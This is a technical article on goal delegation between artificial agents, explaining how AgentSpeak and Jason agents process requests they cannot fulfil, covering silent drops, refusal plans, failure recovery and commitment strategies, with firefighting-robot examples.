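# Goal delegation between artificial agents: what a receiving agent does with a request it cannot fulfil

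## Delegated goals and the ways a request can fail

Goal delegation occurs when one agent, the requester, asks or relies on another, the receiver, to bring about an outcome and lets it choose how. An artificial agent is a program that pursues goals with some independence, such as a robot, a scheduling service, or a language model that works through software tools. Computer scientists have studied how such programs share work since at least 1980, when Smith published the Contract Net, a protocol in which one program announces a task and others bid for it. In *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication*, Vieira, Moreira and colleagues (2011) repeat a complaint by the computer scientist Munindar Singh that the best-known accounts of agent communication focus on the sender and neglect what the receiver does with a message.

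An example from Vieira and colleagues shows why the receiver matters. A fire is spreading through a building. One robot watches from a helicopter, a second commands on the ground, and others fight the fire. The helicopter robot reports that the fire is moving south, and the commander asks the firefighting robot it believes is closest to take up a post on the south side. The example leaves out the firefighting robot's own plans for simplicity, but suppose that none of them would get it there.

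The firefighter's program could discard the message before it becomes a goal, or it could accept the goal, search for a plan, find none and delete the goal. Either outcome is a silent drop if the commander receives no reply. The firefighter could instead send a refusal, which tells the commander before any attempt that the firefighter will not take on the goal. It could agree, set off, get stuck in a corridor and then either send a failure report or send nothing. It could also look for another route, or do something else about the fire. The commander can act only on the information it receives, and it may not be waiting for a reply. In AgentSpeak, the agent-programming language of the example, a program that sends a question pauses its current task until an answer arrives, while a program that sends a request to achieve something continues without waiting.

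### Delegation and adoption

The most useful definitions here come from *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999), by Rino Falcone and Cristiano Castelfranchi, cognitive scientists at Italy's National Research Council. Agent A delegates when it needs or would like agent B to do something and includes that action in its own plan. B adopts a goal when it takes on that goal because A has it, and B keeps the goal only as long as A does. If the commander stops needing a robot in the south, for example, the firefighter no longer has a reason to go there.

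They write the two acts as Delegates(A B x) and Adopts(B A x), where the task x is a pair (α, g), an action and the resulting state of the world. Delegating an action includes delegating some result of it, and delegating a goal includes delegating at least one action that would produce it, though A may not know which. The commander's request therefore assumes that something the firefighter can do ends with it standing at the south post, which the commander may be unable to check.

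Delegation and adoption are separate acts. Each consists of one agent's beliefs, goals and intentions, so either can exist without the other. The commander may count the south post as covered when the firefighter has no goal of covering it, and the firefighter may notice the smoke and head south for the commander's sake before any order arrives. By making a request, an agent tries to get another to adopt the goal it is delegating. Castelfranchi, in *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents* (1997), treats goal delegation and goal adoption as the basic ingredients of commitment and contract, and through them of exchange and cooperation.

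How much the requester specifies also affects what can go wrong. In closed delegation, A gives B a fully specified action to execute. In open delegation, A delegates a result to achieve or an abstract task, and B works out the rest. Falcone and Castelfranchi point out that open delegation always includes delegating the job of finding a plan. A often has no alternative, since B may have local and current knowledge that A lacks. But the request can then fail because B doesn't find a plan.

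Delegation also varies in how much the receiver knows about it. In weak delegation, A exploits something B is going to do anyway, and B need not know. A believes B is able to do it and will do it in time, prefers to get the result through B, and so does not do the job itself. For example, a commander delegates weakly if it leaves the south side unmanned because it has seen a robot heading there. The robot cannot refuse because it has received no request.

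Troquard, Castelfranchi and colleagues (2006), in *Delegation and mental states*, call the middle level mild delegation, which involves pressure without agreement. In their example of the passive case, Gabriela expects her flatmate to clean the bathroom; in the active case, she makes the flatmate do it. Lorini, Troquard and colleagues (2007), in a paper with the same title, formalize the contrast in logic. They prove that an active delegator, who believes that the other agent will not act without intervention, must intend that the other agent act. A passive delegator has no such intention and just waits.

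Strict delegation is a contract. When the firefighter (B) accepts the commander's (A's) request, both believe that A has the goal, that B is committed to A to achieve it, that B intends to achieve it, and that B believes it has the power to do so. Each also believes that the other believes these things. A receiver that knows it has no plan therefore cannot honestly accept, though one that agrees before searching for a plan can do so in good faith and then fail.

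*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theory of how AI systems should exercise delegated authority, still cites this scale as multi-agent research's own account of delegation. At every level, A relies on B's ability, which A can misjudge, so *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends that the trust placed in a receiver match its true capabilities.

### Levels of help

A receiver that adopts a goal may still do something other than what the requester asked. *Redefining User Expectations* (2023), a study of museum robots built on Falcone and Castelfranchi's theory, lists seven levels of help. Five are basic, and the other two combine a changed plan with doing either less or more than asked. The examples below extend the firefighting case.

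| Level | What the receiver does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sub help | Achieves only part of the goal | Gets as far as the stairwell and holds there |
| Literal help | Does exactly what the requester delegated | Takes the south post |
| Over help | Does more, without changing the requester's plan | Takes the post and clears a path for a second robot |
| Critical help | Achieves the result but changes the plan | Takes the post by an outside ladder, not the corridor named in the order |
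| Hyper-critical help | Serves an interest the requester had not considered, in place of the task | Leaves the post empty to carry out a trapped person |

A robot that cannot reach the post cannot give literal, over or critical help, because all three deliver the result. That leaves sub help and hyper-critical help, both of which are easy to misread from a distance. *Effects of Robot's Adaptive Autonomy on Users Experience in a Museum Scenario* (Cantucci, Marini and Falcone) describes sub help as what happens when a robot fails at the task it adopted but still achieves a sub-goal. A requester that hears only of activity near the south post may well mistake this partial failure for success.

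When an agent does something other than the literal task, the requester may like the result but be less satisfied with the agent's choice. Cantucci and colleagues had a small humanoid robot offer 84 museum visitors in Rome two virtual tours each. One tour kept to the artistic period the visitor had asked for (literal help). For the other, the robot also considered how crowded the simulated rooms were and how important works from other periods might be (critical help). On a five-point scale, visitors rated the second tour higher (3.52 against 3.17) but were less satisfied with the robot's choice given their stated tastes (3.48 against 3.82). The risk is greater for a commander coordinating several robots than for a museum visitor because, as Falcone and Castelfranchi warn, one agent's unilateral change to a shared plan can interfere with other parts of it or waste resources.

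### How a BDI agent finds a plan

The firefighting robots are BDI agents, which stands for beliefs, desires and intentions. The terms come from the philosophy of practical reasoning, but in a program they refer to data structures. Beliefs are stored statements about the world, and AgentSpeak tags each one with its source, which can be the agent's own sensors, another agent, or the agent itself. Desires are goals, the states of affairs the agent is to bring about. Intentions are the plans it is carrying out.

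These agents usually choose from a library of plans that programmers have written in advance, because working out a plan from first principles can take too long for a machine that has to respond in real time. The approach goes back to the Procedural Reasoning System, which Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky introduced in 1987. Each plan has a trigger (the goal or event it is for), a context (the conditions under which it may run) and a body (the steps). In an example from Vieira and colleagues, a plan for booking concert tickets has the goal of booking seats as its trigger, the telephone not being busy as its context, and a body that begins with looking up the venue's number and calling it.

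When a new goal arrives, the program first searches the library for relevant plans, those whose trigger matches the goal. It then keeps the applicable ones, whose context follows from the agent's current beliefs, and picks one to run. When the telephone is busy, the booking plan is relevant but not applicable.

Both stages depend on the agent's plans and beliefs, not directly on the state of the world. A firefighter that wrongly believes the stairs are blocked will judge its stair-climbing plan inapplicable. A robot that can physically drive south still has no relevant plan for doing so if no programmer wrote one.

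### Requests as speech acts

A request between agents is a speech act. The idea comes from the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle, who held that speaking is a way of acting, in which the speaker tries to change something, usually in the hearer's mind. Between programs, a speech act is a message meant to change the receiver's beliefs or goals, labelled with the intended kind of change. The helicopter robot's report is meant to change the commander's beliefs, and the commander's order is meant to change the firefighter's goals.

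The sender chooses a message's label but does not control its effect. Some speech acts are also valid only when the parties have a certain relationship. A command, unlike a request, presupposes that the hearer is the speaker's subordinate.

### Five situations behind the same silence

The levels of help assume a receiver that has understood the task and means to help. *Delegation-based conflicts between client and contractor* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 2000) explicitly sets aside conflicts that come from misunderstanding or from the helper's personal interest. A commander facing an empty post cannot set these causes aside. It has at least five explanations to consider, and each calls for a different next step.

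The firefighter may not have understood. AgentSpeak compares goals with triggers by their form, so the words have to match. If the commander's order uses the term "fight_post" and the firefighter's programmer wrote a plan for "take_position", the search finds nothing relevant, and the robot behaves exactly as if it lacked the skill. The remedy is to reword the order. (A lost message or a crashed robot produces the same silence, and rewording will not help there.)

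The receiving agent may lack permission. Before an AgentSpeak program adopts a request as a goal, it applies a test of social acceptability written by the programmer. For a request to achieve something, the test would normally check whether the sender has enough power over the receiver; the firefighters would probably use rank. If the request fails the test, the program discards the message. The action itself may also be forbidden, as when the only route south leads through an area that the robot's role does not allow it to enter. In both cases the commander needs someone with more authority.

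The firefighter may also be unwilling to do it. In *Goal Generation and Adoption in Hierarchical Agent Models*, Luck and d'Inverno (1995) distinguish objects such as a coffee cup, which takes on the goal of storing coffee as soon as someone pours, from autonomous agents, which have motivations of their own and help only when helping serves them. One of their robots fits tyres on a production line but may generate a goal of recharging when its power is low, or of pausing before it overheats. Getting such an agent to adopt a goal takes negotiation or persuasion. In *Goal Formation through Interaction in the Situation Calculus*, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2020) borrow from psychiatry sixteen ways in which an agent's goals may change when it hears another's proposal. These range from adopting all of the other's goals to keeping its own unchanged, which they link to recent work on agent "rebellion".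 All sixteen depend on which proposals the agent keeps, not on whether it has the means to carry them out. In AgentSpeak, unwillingness is hard to distinguish from lack of permission even inside the receiver, because the acceptability test can also cover whether the agent wishes to do the sender a favour.

The last two situations arise when the firefighter lacks a plan it can use. If it has relevant plans but none is applicable, it cannot act now. It makes sense for the commander to wait and ask again, because the stairs may clear or the firefighter's beliefs about them may change. If it has no relevant plan, it can never achieve the goal unless its plan library changes, so waiting alone is useless. AgentSpeak lets one agent send another a plan to add to its library, but if no agent sends a suitable one, the commander has to find a different robot.

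Vieira and colleagues sketch a reply, "cannotDo", for a receiver that will not adopt a goal, and add that a more elaborate version could explain why. With the bare reply, the commander at least knows that the receiver has not adopted the goal, but it still has to guess whether to reword the order, wait for the stairs to clear or send another robot.

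## What an agent does with a request it has no plan for

An AgentSpeak agent that receives a request it has no plan for deletes the request and sends no reply. This follows from Vieira and colleagues' operational semantics for how AgentSpeak programs process messages, a set of rules that lists the steps that can change a running program's state. The rules do not cover how a program recovers when a plan fails. Jason, a popular Java program that runs an extended version of AgentSpeak, has a recovery mechanism that may give the receiver a chance to reply.

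### The receiver's state

The rules act on these parts of an agent's state:

- *bs* and *ps*, its beliefs and its plan library.
- *In* and *Out*, its inbox and outbox.
- *E*, the events it has yet to deal with.
- *I*, its intentions. Each one is a stack of plans, with the plan for a subgoal on top of the plan that needs it.
- *ε*, *R* and *Ap*, the event it is working on and the relevant and applicable plans it has found for that event. These are temporary, and the next lookup overwrites them.

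An event is a pair ⟨te, i⟩. The triggering event, te, is the change. For example, +!g means that the agent has a new goal g. The second part, i, is the intention behind the event. When a running plan needs a subgoal, i is that plan's stack, which waits until the agent has achieved the subgoal. When an event comes from outside, as goals from other agents and everything the agent perceives do, no plan is waiting on it, so i is the empty intention, ⊤.

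In each cycle, the agent processes a message, picks an event, looks for a plan to handle it, and carries out one step of one intention.

### The rules for a request

A request has the form m = ⟨mid, id, Achieve, g⟩, where mid is the message number, id is the sender, Achieve is the kind of message and g is the requested goal. In the table, a prime marks a new value and ∅ is the empty set.

| Rule | Condition | Effect | Next step |
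|---|---|---|---|
| Achieve | The agent picks m from In, and SocAcc(id, Achieve, g) is true | In′ = In \ {m}; E′ = E ∪ {⟨+!g, ⊤⟩} | Pick an event |
| NotSocAcc | The agent picks m from In, and SocAcc(id, Achieve, g) is false | In′ = In \ {m} | Pick an event |
| SelEv1 | The agent picks ⟨te, i⟩ from E | E′ = E \ {⟨te, i⟩}; ε′ = ⟨te, i⟩ | Find relevant plans |
| SelEv2 | E = ∅ | None | Pick an intention to run |
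| Rel1 | RelPlans(ps, te) ≠ ∅ | R′ = RelPlans(ps, te) | Find applicable plans |
| Rel2 | RelPlans(ps, te) = ∅ | None | Pick another event |
| Appl1 | AppPlans(bs, R) ≠ ∅ | Ap′ = AppPlans(bs, R) | Pick a plan |
| Appl2 | AppPlans(bs, R) = ∅ | None | Pick an intention to run |

SocAcc is the programmer's test of social acceptability. It takes the sender, the kind of message and the content as inputs, so it can be used to check whether the sender has the standing to ask for the goal. Vieira and colleagues compare it to the "cause to want" condition in Cohen and Perrault's 1979 theory of speech acts, which links a speaker's request for something to the hearer coming to want it. The rules do not require SocAcc to consult the plan library, so a robot can accept an order from its commander and only then look for a way to carry it out.

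If the request passes, the Achieve rule turns it into an event. Under the definitions used in *Semantics for the Jason Variant of AgentSpeak* (Bordini and Hübner, 2010), an agent desires g when +!g is in its event set, and intends g once a plan for g is among its intentions. A receiver with no plan for g therefore adopts g as a desire, but only until SelEv1 removes the event from the set.

The agent then looks for relevant plans:

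RelPlans(ps, te) = {(p, θ) : p ∈ ps and {te} ⊨ TrEv(p)θ}

Here TrEv(p) is the trigger of plan p, and θ is a substitution, a set of values for the plan's variables that makes the trigger match the event. From the relevant plans, the agent keeps the applicable ones:

AppPlans(bs, R) = {(p, θ′ ∘ θ) : (p, θ) ∈ R and bs ⊨ Ctxt(p)θθ′}

Ctxt(p) is the plan's context, which must follow from the agent's beliefs once θ′ fills in any remaining variables. A negated condition counts as true whenever the agent lacks the corresponding belief, so the programmer's phrasing matters. A robot that has no beliefs about the stairs can use a plan that requires the stairs not to be blocked, but not one that requires them to be clear.

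The rules Rel2 and Appl2 apply when a search for a plan finds nothing. Neither has to delete the event, because SelEv1 has already removed it from E, the set of events. After Rel2 the agent picks another event in the same cycle, and after Appl2 it returns to the plans it is already running, but other agents cannot observe this difference.

### One order, four outcomes

In the firefighting example, r2 is the commander and r3 the firefighter. When the order arrives, r3's inbox contains ⟨mid₂, r2, Achieve, fight_post(r3, south)⟩. Vieira and colleagues leave out r3's plans, so the traces below assume that it has at most this one for the order:

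+!fight_post(X, D) : stairs_clear ← go(D)

The plan's trigger is the goal that robot X take up a post on side D. Its context is the belief that the stairs are clear, and its body sends the action go(D) to the motors. In the trace with no relevant plan, a plan for "take_position" replaces this one in the library. The robot starts idle, and e stands for the event ⟨+!fight_post(r3, south), ⊤⟩. The table omits the steps that only pick a plan or an intention.

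| Situation | Rule | E afterwards | Out afterwards | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r2 has no standing | NotSocAcc | ∅ | ∅ | The order leaves the inbox |
| | SelEv2 | ∅ | ∅ | None |
| No relevant plan | Achieve | {e} | ∅ | The order leaves the inbox |
| | SelEv1 | ∅ | ∅ | ε = e |
| | Rel2 | ∅ | ∅ | None |
| | SelEv2 | ∅ | ∅ | None |
| Relevant plan, stairs not known to be clear | Achieve | {e} | ∅ | The order leaves the inbox |
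| | SelEv1 | ∅ | ∅ | ε = e |
| | Rel1 | ∅ | ∅ | R contains the plan, with X = r3 and D = south |
| | Appl2 | ∅ | ∅ | None |
| Applicable plan | Achieve | {e} | ∅ | The order leaves the inbox |
| | SelEv1 | ∅ | ∅ | ε = e |
| | Rel1 | ∅ | ∅ | R contains the plan |
| | Appl1 | ∅ | ∅ | Ap contains the plan |
| | ExtEv | ∅ | ∅ | The plan becomes an intention |
| | Action | ∅ | ∅ | The motors receive go(south) |
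| | ClrInt1 | ∅ | ∅ | r3 deletes the finished plan |

When r3 does not act on the order, its inbox, event set and outbox all end up empty, whether the obstacle was r2's standing, a missing plan or the stairs. The commander cannot tell which it was, and r3 could not explain later, because the rules add no belief that it received an order.

The outbox also stays empty when r3 has an applicable plan, because nothing in that plan sends a message. The commander would have to see the robot at its post to know that the order had worked. If the post is empty, r3 may still have tried to get there. These rules have no way for an action to fail, so the plan ends once the motors have received go(south), even if the robot gets stuck in a corridor.

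The request might also still be waiting to be processed. Programmers supply the functions that select the next message and the next event, and a biased function could pass over the request forever. To prove that two agents can come to share a belief, Vieira and colleagues have to assume that these functions are fair, meaning that they eventually select every event and intention.

In AgentSpeak, only requests rely on the receiver's plans to produce a reply. If r2 instead asks whether r3 believes the stairs are clear, and the question passes SocAcc, the rule for questions itself puts a yes or no answer in r3's outbox.

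The reason is probably that the rule for missing plans comes from the original language, where outside events came only from perception. Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge, in *Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns* (2006), explain that when an agent has no relevant plan for something it perceives, the event is generally not significant for that agent, so the agent can ignore it. That makes sense for a robot whose sensors register many changes that call for no action, but not for a request, which matters to the sender whether or not the receiver has a plan. Yet a request enters the event set with the same ⊤ as a perception, and Rel2 applies to both.

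### What the commander has left

The commander's program would wait for a reply after asking a question but not after giving an order, because AgentSpeak has a different sending rule for each. The rule for questions takes the current plan out of the set I and stores it with the message number in another set, SI, until a reply with the same number arrives. The rule for orders, which are sent as Achieve messages, only adds the message to Out, so the rest of the plan stays in I, ready to run.

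If sending the order was the last step of r2's plan, the plan is now complete and r2 deletes it. Delivery removes the message from r2's outbox. The commander then has no record of the outstanding order, unless its programmer had it store the order as a belief. It would send the order again only if something triggered the plan again, such as a new report from the helicopter.

This also limits what a timeout can do. Vieira and colleagues suggest that when a reply is overdue, the messaging software could resume the waiting plan and make it fail so that the agent can recover, but a request leaves no waiting plan to resume. The Jason (2024) release notes show the same gap in practice. Since 2006, Jason programmers have been able to set a time limit on a question, and an unanswered question has its own error label, "ask_failed". The notes list no such label for an unfulfilled request.

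### Refusing takes a plan

Vieira and colleagues point out that what an agent does after accepting a message "completely depends on the particular plans" in its library. They add that, if a suitable plan exists, the agent could drop the goal or tell the requester that it noted the request but could not adopt the goal as expected.

A suitable plan here has to be one whose trigger matches the requested goal, because nothing else in the rules responds to +!g. For r3, it could look like this:

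+!fight_post(X, D) : not stairs_clear ← .send(r2, tell, cannotDo(fight_post(X, D)))

With this plan in the library, r3 no longer drops the order silently when it does not know that the stairs are clear. Rel1 finds both plans, Appl1 keeps only the refusal, and running it puts a message to r2 in the outbox. The interpreter treats the refusal like any other plan for the goal. By Bordini and Hübner's definition, r3 even intends to take the south post while it runs the refusal plan, because the definition depends only on a plan's trigger, not on its body.

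An agent can therefore refuse a request only if a programmer foresaw that request. A robot whose programmer never thought of "fight_post" has no plan for either taking the post or declining it. The robot can refuse familiar requests that it cannot meet at the moment, but it does not reply to unfamiliar ones.

The refusal above also hard-codes r2's name, because the printed Achieve rule does not record who sent the goal. An agent that accepts a statement from r2 stores the belief with r2 as its source, but an agent that accepts a request stores only +!g. The requester's name is available to the refusing plan only if the programmer fixed it in advance or the requester included it in the request, as the requester does in the feedback plans that Vieira and colleagues sketch.

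Jason removes both restrictions. It attaches the sender to the goal as an annotation, and since version 0.8 (May 2006) a variable can stand for the whole goal in a trigger. The release notes give this example:

+!X[source(S)] : not friend(S) ← .send(S, tell, no)

With this one plan, the receiver answers "no" to any goal X from any agent S that it does not count as a friend, including goals its programmer did not anticipate. Programmers can also write narrower plans. According to Jason's documentation, a plan for +!g handles g whatever its annotations, while a plan for +!g[a] handles g only when it carries the annotation a. So a firefighter could have one plan for r2's orders and another for everyone else's.

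A catch-all plan is harder to use for refusing only what the agent cannot do. If its context is always true, it applies to every goal, and the function that picks among applicable plans may choose the refusal even when the agent has a working plan. The catch-all plan can also match the agent's own subgoals, which have carried the annotation source(self) since 2008, so the programmer has to exclude them.

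### Does the receiver stay autonomous?

According to Vieira and colleagues, one simple test determines only whether an agent takes on another's goal, and the agent's plans determine what it does next. They make this point because they expect readers to worry that such a simple test leaves the agent little autonomy.

This is true in that a request cannot make the receiver act. The commander can add an event to r3's event set, but r3 moves only if it has a plan for that event and the plan's context holds. But a robot with an empty plan library would be just as free by this standard, since no order can make it act. The rules do not distinguish an agent that has weighed a request and declined it from one that has no way to respond. On Luck and d'Inverno's account, an autonomous agent helps when helping serves its own motivations, so failing to act for lack of a plan is not a motivated refusal.

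The defence is also weaker when the receiver objects to the sender. In the printed rules, only SocAcc has access to the sender's name, and a request that fails SocAcc is dropped without a reply. If r3 lets the request through so that it can refuse openly, it no longer has the sender's name. r3 can ignore a request because r2 sent it, but it cannot tell r2 so unless r2 put its own name in the request.

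The larger problem is that other agents can change the plan library. A "tell-how" message adds plans to the receiver's library and an "untell-how" message removes them, and Vieira and colleagues acknowledge that both depend only on SocAcc. Suppose r3 accepts both kinds of message from its commander, r2. Then r2 can delete r3's refusal plan, send a plan for "fight_post" with no conditions, and give the order. r3's plans no longer protect its independence, which now depends only on SocAcc, the simple test that worried readers to begin with. The formal rules do not record where a plan came from, although Jason can store this in the plan's label.

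Vieira and colleagues leave it to programmers to write plans that make an agent "sufficiently autonomous" for its purpose, and do not claim that their rules guarantee autonomy. Under these rules, an agent can consider requests and refuse some of them, but by default it ignores any request it has no plan for.

### Plan failure in Jason

Vieira and colleagues note that a practical interpreter normally activates a plan-failure mechanism when it has no plan for an event, instead of simply discarding the event. They omit this mechanism for clarity. In Jason it uses the event −!g, the deletion of goal g. Anand Rao, who created AgentSpeak in 1996, included such events in its syntax but never explained what they meant. Hübner and colleagues defined −!g to mean that the agent has failed to achieve g.

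In Jason, a goal can fail because the agent has no relevant or applicable plan, a test of its beliefs comes out false, or an action fails. The programmer can write a plan with the trigger −!g to handle the failure of goal g. This plan often has to clean up before the agent tries again, because a robot that has driven halfway down the wrong corridor cannot undo that just by choosing another plan. The plan −!g : true ← !g retries the goal after every failure. If the agent should not retry, the programmer leaves out any plan for −!g, and Jason normally drops the whole intention.

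Bordini and Hübner's rules handle a blocked corridor when the robot has already started to carry out an order. The rules suspend the plan while an action is under way and wait for the result. If the corridor is blocked, go(south) returns false and r3 gets the event −!fight_post(r3, south), which can trigger a plan that sends a failure report.

If the failed goal was a step in a larger plan, the failure can also spread. According to the Jason FAQ, since version 2.5 (June 2020), a failure inside a recovery plan passes down the stack until it reaches a goal with its own recovery plan. If there is none, Jason removes the intention and prints a message on the console. A delegated goal is at the bottom of its own stack, so no goal below it can handle the failure. The larger plan that needed the south post belongs to r2, and r3's failure events do not reach other agents.

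### A delegated goal with no plan and nothing behind it

Jason's behavior is less clear when r3 never starts a plan. The goal came from another agent, so its event has the empty intention, and Jason's documents differ on whether a failure event follows.

The FAQ suggests that no failure event arises when a robot has no plan for an order. It states that the event, −!g, arises only when a running plan for g fails, and the passage it quotes from the Jason manual deals with subgoals inside a running plan. But that passage describes failure events as not yet formalised, so it predates Bordini and Hübner's 2010 formalisation, and the FAQ warns that it is not fully up to date for version 3.2.

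Bordini and Hübner's rules produce a different result when r3 has a relevant plan but cannot use it. They rewrite Appl2 so that a new goal with no applicable plan produces ⟨−!g, i⟩ for any intention i, and they class events from agent communication as having an empty intention. A robot that does not know that the stairs are clear would therefore get a failure event for the order. But they leave Rel2 unchanged, so it still discards an order with no relevant plan. They also list combining their rules with the rules for messages as future work, which may be why neither set covers this case explicitly.

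In September 2008, the developer jomifred (2008) submitted a revision of Jason's source code that uses one routine for both kinds of missing plan. The routine applies to any new goal and looks for a plan triggered by −!g. If the agent has one, the routine creates the failure event; otherwise, it logs warnings. A test in the same revision has a plan call a subgoal, j, for which no plan exists, and checks that the recovery plan for −!j runs.

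| What r3 lacks | Vieira and colleagues' rules | Bordini and Hübner's rules | Jason's code in 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any relevant plan | Drops the goal | Drops the goal | Creates −!g if r3 has a plan for it; otherwise logs a warning |
| An applicable plan | Drops the goal | Creates −!g | Creates −!g if r3 has a plan for it; otherwise logs a warning |

The code is the best evidence of what Jason does, and the release notes up to version 3.3 (February 2024) list no change that would reverse that behaviour. A delegated goal with no usable plan therefore most likely still triggers the receiver's recovery plan, if there is one. If there is none, Jason drops the goal and leaves a warning on the receiver's side, where a human developer might read it. Jason itself does not send the requester anything in either case.

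A recovery plan can report more than "cannotDo". Since version 1.2 (January 2009), Jason has labelled each failure event with its cause. The label "no_relevant" means the agent has no plan for such a goal, and "no_applicable" means it has one but cannot use it now. A third label, "no_option", means the agent had applicable plans but picked none. If r3 passed the label on, the commander would know whether to wait for the stairs, or instead to reword the order or send another robot.

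Recovery plans also suit unforeseen requests better than a catch-all refusal does. Since Jason accepts a variable as a trigger, a single plan for −!X could cover any goal. It would not compete with working plans, which respond to +!g. The error label helps the recovery plan choose the right message. If the robot found no usable plan for the requested goal, it should send a refusal because it has not attempted anything, even though Jason classes the event as a failure. If an action or a test failed while a plan was running, it should send a failure report.

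In Vieira and colleagues' rules, a requester that withdraws a goal also causes the event −!g in the receiver. If an interpreter followed both sets of rules exactly, a commander that cancelled its order could receive a message that the order was impossible, unless the recovery plan checked the error label first. Recovery plans also cannot answer a request that fails SocAcc, because that request never becomes a goal.

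## When an agent should drop a goal it has adopted

In AgentSpeak, the firefighter loses its order because the language stores a goal as an event and removes that event before looking for a plan. An agent can decide when to give up a goal only if the goal outlasts the search for a plan, as a declarative goal does. A declarative goal describes a state to reach, such as not being thirsty, whereas a procedural goal is a task to carry out, such as drinking water. *Dynamics of Declarative Goals in Agent Programming* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and colleagues, 2005) explains that a declarative goal stays in the agent's goal base (its store of goals) when a plan fails, so the agent can try a different plan or wait for better circumstances.

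A declarative goal also lets the program check whether the goal has been achieved. The firefighter's plan in the earlier traces ended once the motors had received go(south), even if the robot then got stuck. If the goal is instead to be at the south post, the program can compare that goal with its beliefs and find that the robot has not arrived.

### Three commitment strategies

A commitment strategy determines how long an agent keeps a goal. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) defines three such strategies in a branching-time logic, where each moment has many possible futures. ◇φ means that φ is true at some point on a path into the future. "Inevitable" means on every path, and "optional" means on at least one. BEL, GOAL and INTEND mark what the agent believes, has as a goal and intends, and p U q means that p holds until q does, or forever if q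 never does. Below, I stands for INTEND(inevitable ◇φ), the intention to bring about φ.

| Strategy | Axiom | The agent keeps the intention until it |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | I → inevitable(I U BEL(φ)) | believes φ |
| Single-minded | I → inevitable(I U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ))) | believes φ, or stops believing that φ is possible |
| Open-minded | I → inevitable(I U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ))) | believes φ, or stops having φ as a goal |

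Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will inevitably come to believe that it has succeeded, because another of their axioms requires every intention to end eventually. If the south post is unreachable, that belief must be false.

Under the single-minded axiom, an agent may drop a goal once it stops believing that the goal is possible. The condition is usually summarised more strictly, as believing that the goal is impossible. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues use the stricter version, in which the agent must believe that no possible course of events leads to φ. A firefighter that cannot tell whether the stairs will ever clear may drop its goal under the first version but not under the second.

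Under open-minded commitment, an agent also drops a goal it comes to believe is impossible, because in this logic an agent can have a goal only if it believes the goal is achievable. Rao and Georgeff also describe a mixed strategy in which the agent is open-minded about its ends and single-minded about the means.

### Commitment to another agent's goal

Van Riemsdijk and colleagues describe an open-minded strategy, in which an agent drops a goal when the motivation for it has gone. If an agent plans to fly to New York for a workshop and the organisers cancel it, the agent can drop the goal even though the trip is still possible.

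The motivation for a delegated goal lies with the requester. Falcone and Castelfranchi define adoption so that a receiver keeps the goal only as long as the requester has it. Adoption by this definition therefore requires open-minded commitment. Suppose a commander sends a firefighting robot south, but the fire turns north and the commander no longer needs a robot there. A blind or single-minded robot keeps heading south, while an open-minded one turns back only if it learns that the commander's goal has changed. Its own sensors will not normally show this, so without a message from the commander it behaves like a single-minded robot.

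The commander knows whether the post still matters, but only the firefighter can see whether the stairs are passable. Each needs information from the other to make a good decision about dropping the goal.

### When a plan fails but the goal does not

A plan fails when one of its actions or subgoals fails, but the goal does not necessarily fail with it. Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues (2007) note in *Aborting Tasks in BDI Agents* that an agent may declare a goal failed after one unsuccessful plan, or only after trying every alternative.

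Sardina and Padgham, in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning* (2007), illustrate the choice with an agent that wants to quench its thirst and adopts the subgoal of buying a can of soda. The shop has sold out of soda but has bottled water. An AgentSpeak agent may drop the whole goal of quenching its thirst, because the language allows it to discard an intention as soon as the next step is blocked. An agent written in CAN or CANPLAN, two earlier languages with declarative goals, may wait indefinitely for a soda delivery. An agent written in CANPLAN2, Sardina and Padgham's own language, gives up on soda and buys water.

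The behaviour comes from two rules. In the first, P₁ ▷ P₂ means that the agent is running P₁ and holding P₂ in reserve, B is its beliefs, A is the list of actions it has performed, and nil is a finished program:

⟨B, A, P₁ ▷ P₂⟩ → ⟨B′, A′, P₂′⟩, if P₁ ≠ nil, P₁ cannot take a step, and ⟨B, A, P₂⟩ → ⟨B′, A′, P₂′⟩

CANPLAN2 added the last condition, which lets the agent switch to P₂ only if P₂ can take a step now. CANPLAN dropped a blocked P₁ without checking P₂, so the agent could abandon its current strategy and then find that it had nothing better.

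The second rule covers declarative goals, which have the form Goal(φs, P, φf): achieve φs by running P, and fail if φf becomes true.

Goal(φs, P₁ ▷ P₂, φf) → Goal(φs, P₂ ▷ P₂, φf), if P₁ ≠ P₂, P₁ cannot take a step, and B does not entail φs ∨ φf

Here P₂ is the original set of plans for the goal, so the rule restarts the goal from the beginning. The condition P₁ ≠ P₂ stops the agent from restarting a goal that it has only just restarted. In the shop, the two rules work together like this:

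1. The agent finds no soda, so its plan for buying soda cannot continue.
2. The second rule restarts the soda goal with all its original plans.
3. None of those plans is applicable. P₁ now equals P₂, so the agent cannot restart again, and the soda goal is blocked.
4. One level up, buying soda is the P₁ of the thirst goal, and buying water is in its P₂. The water plan can take a step, so the first rule drops soda and starts on water.

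In CAN and CANPLAN, the agent gets stuck at the third step because these languages restart an unachieved goal whenever its plan is blocked. The goal itself therefore never counts as blocked, and the agent never turns to the water.

Suppose the thirsty agent sends a robot to buy the soda. The robot has the goal of buying soda, but only the requester has the goal of quenching thirst and the water plan that serves it. Sardina and Padgham prove that a CANPLAN2 agent drops a declarative goal only if it believes φs, believes φf, or no longer needs the goal for a higher one. If the robot has no higher goal, only the first two reasons apply, and it may wait for soda as long as a CAN agent would. The requester could switch to water at once, but only if it learned that the soda had run out.

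The programmer can prevent the endless wait by choosing φf well. For the firefighter, φf could be that the stairs have collapsed or that the commander has cancelled the order. The order also has to become a declarative goal, because CANPLAN2 treats an achievement event from outside as an ordinary event and deletes any blocked intention that contains no active declarative goal. A request that arrived this way and had no usable plan would disappear, much as it does in AgentSpeak.

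### Dropping a goal in code

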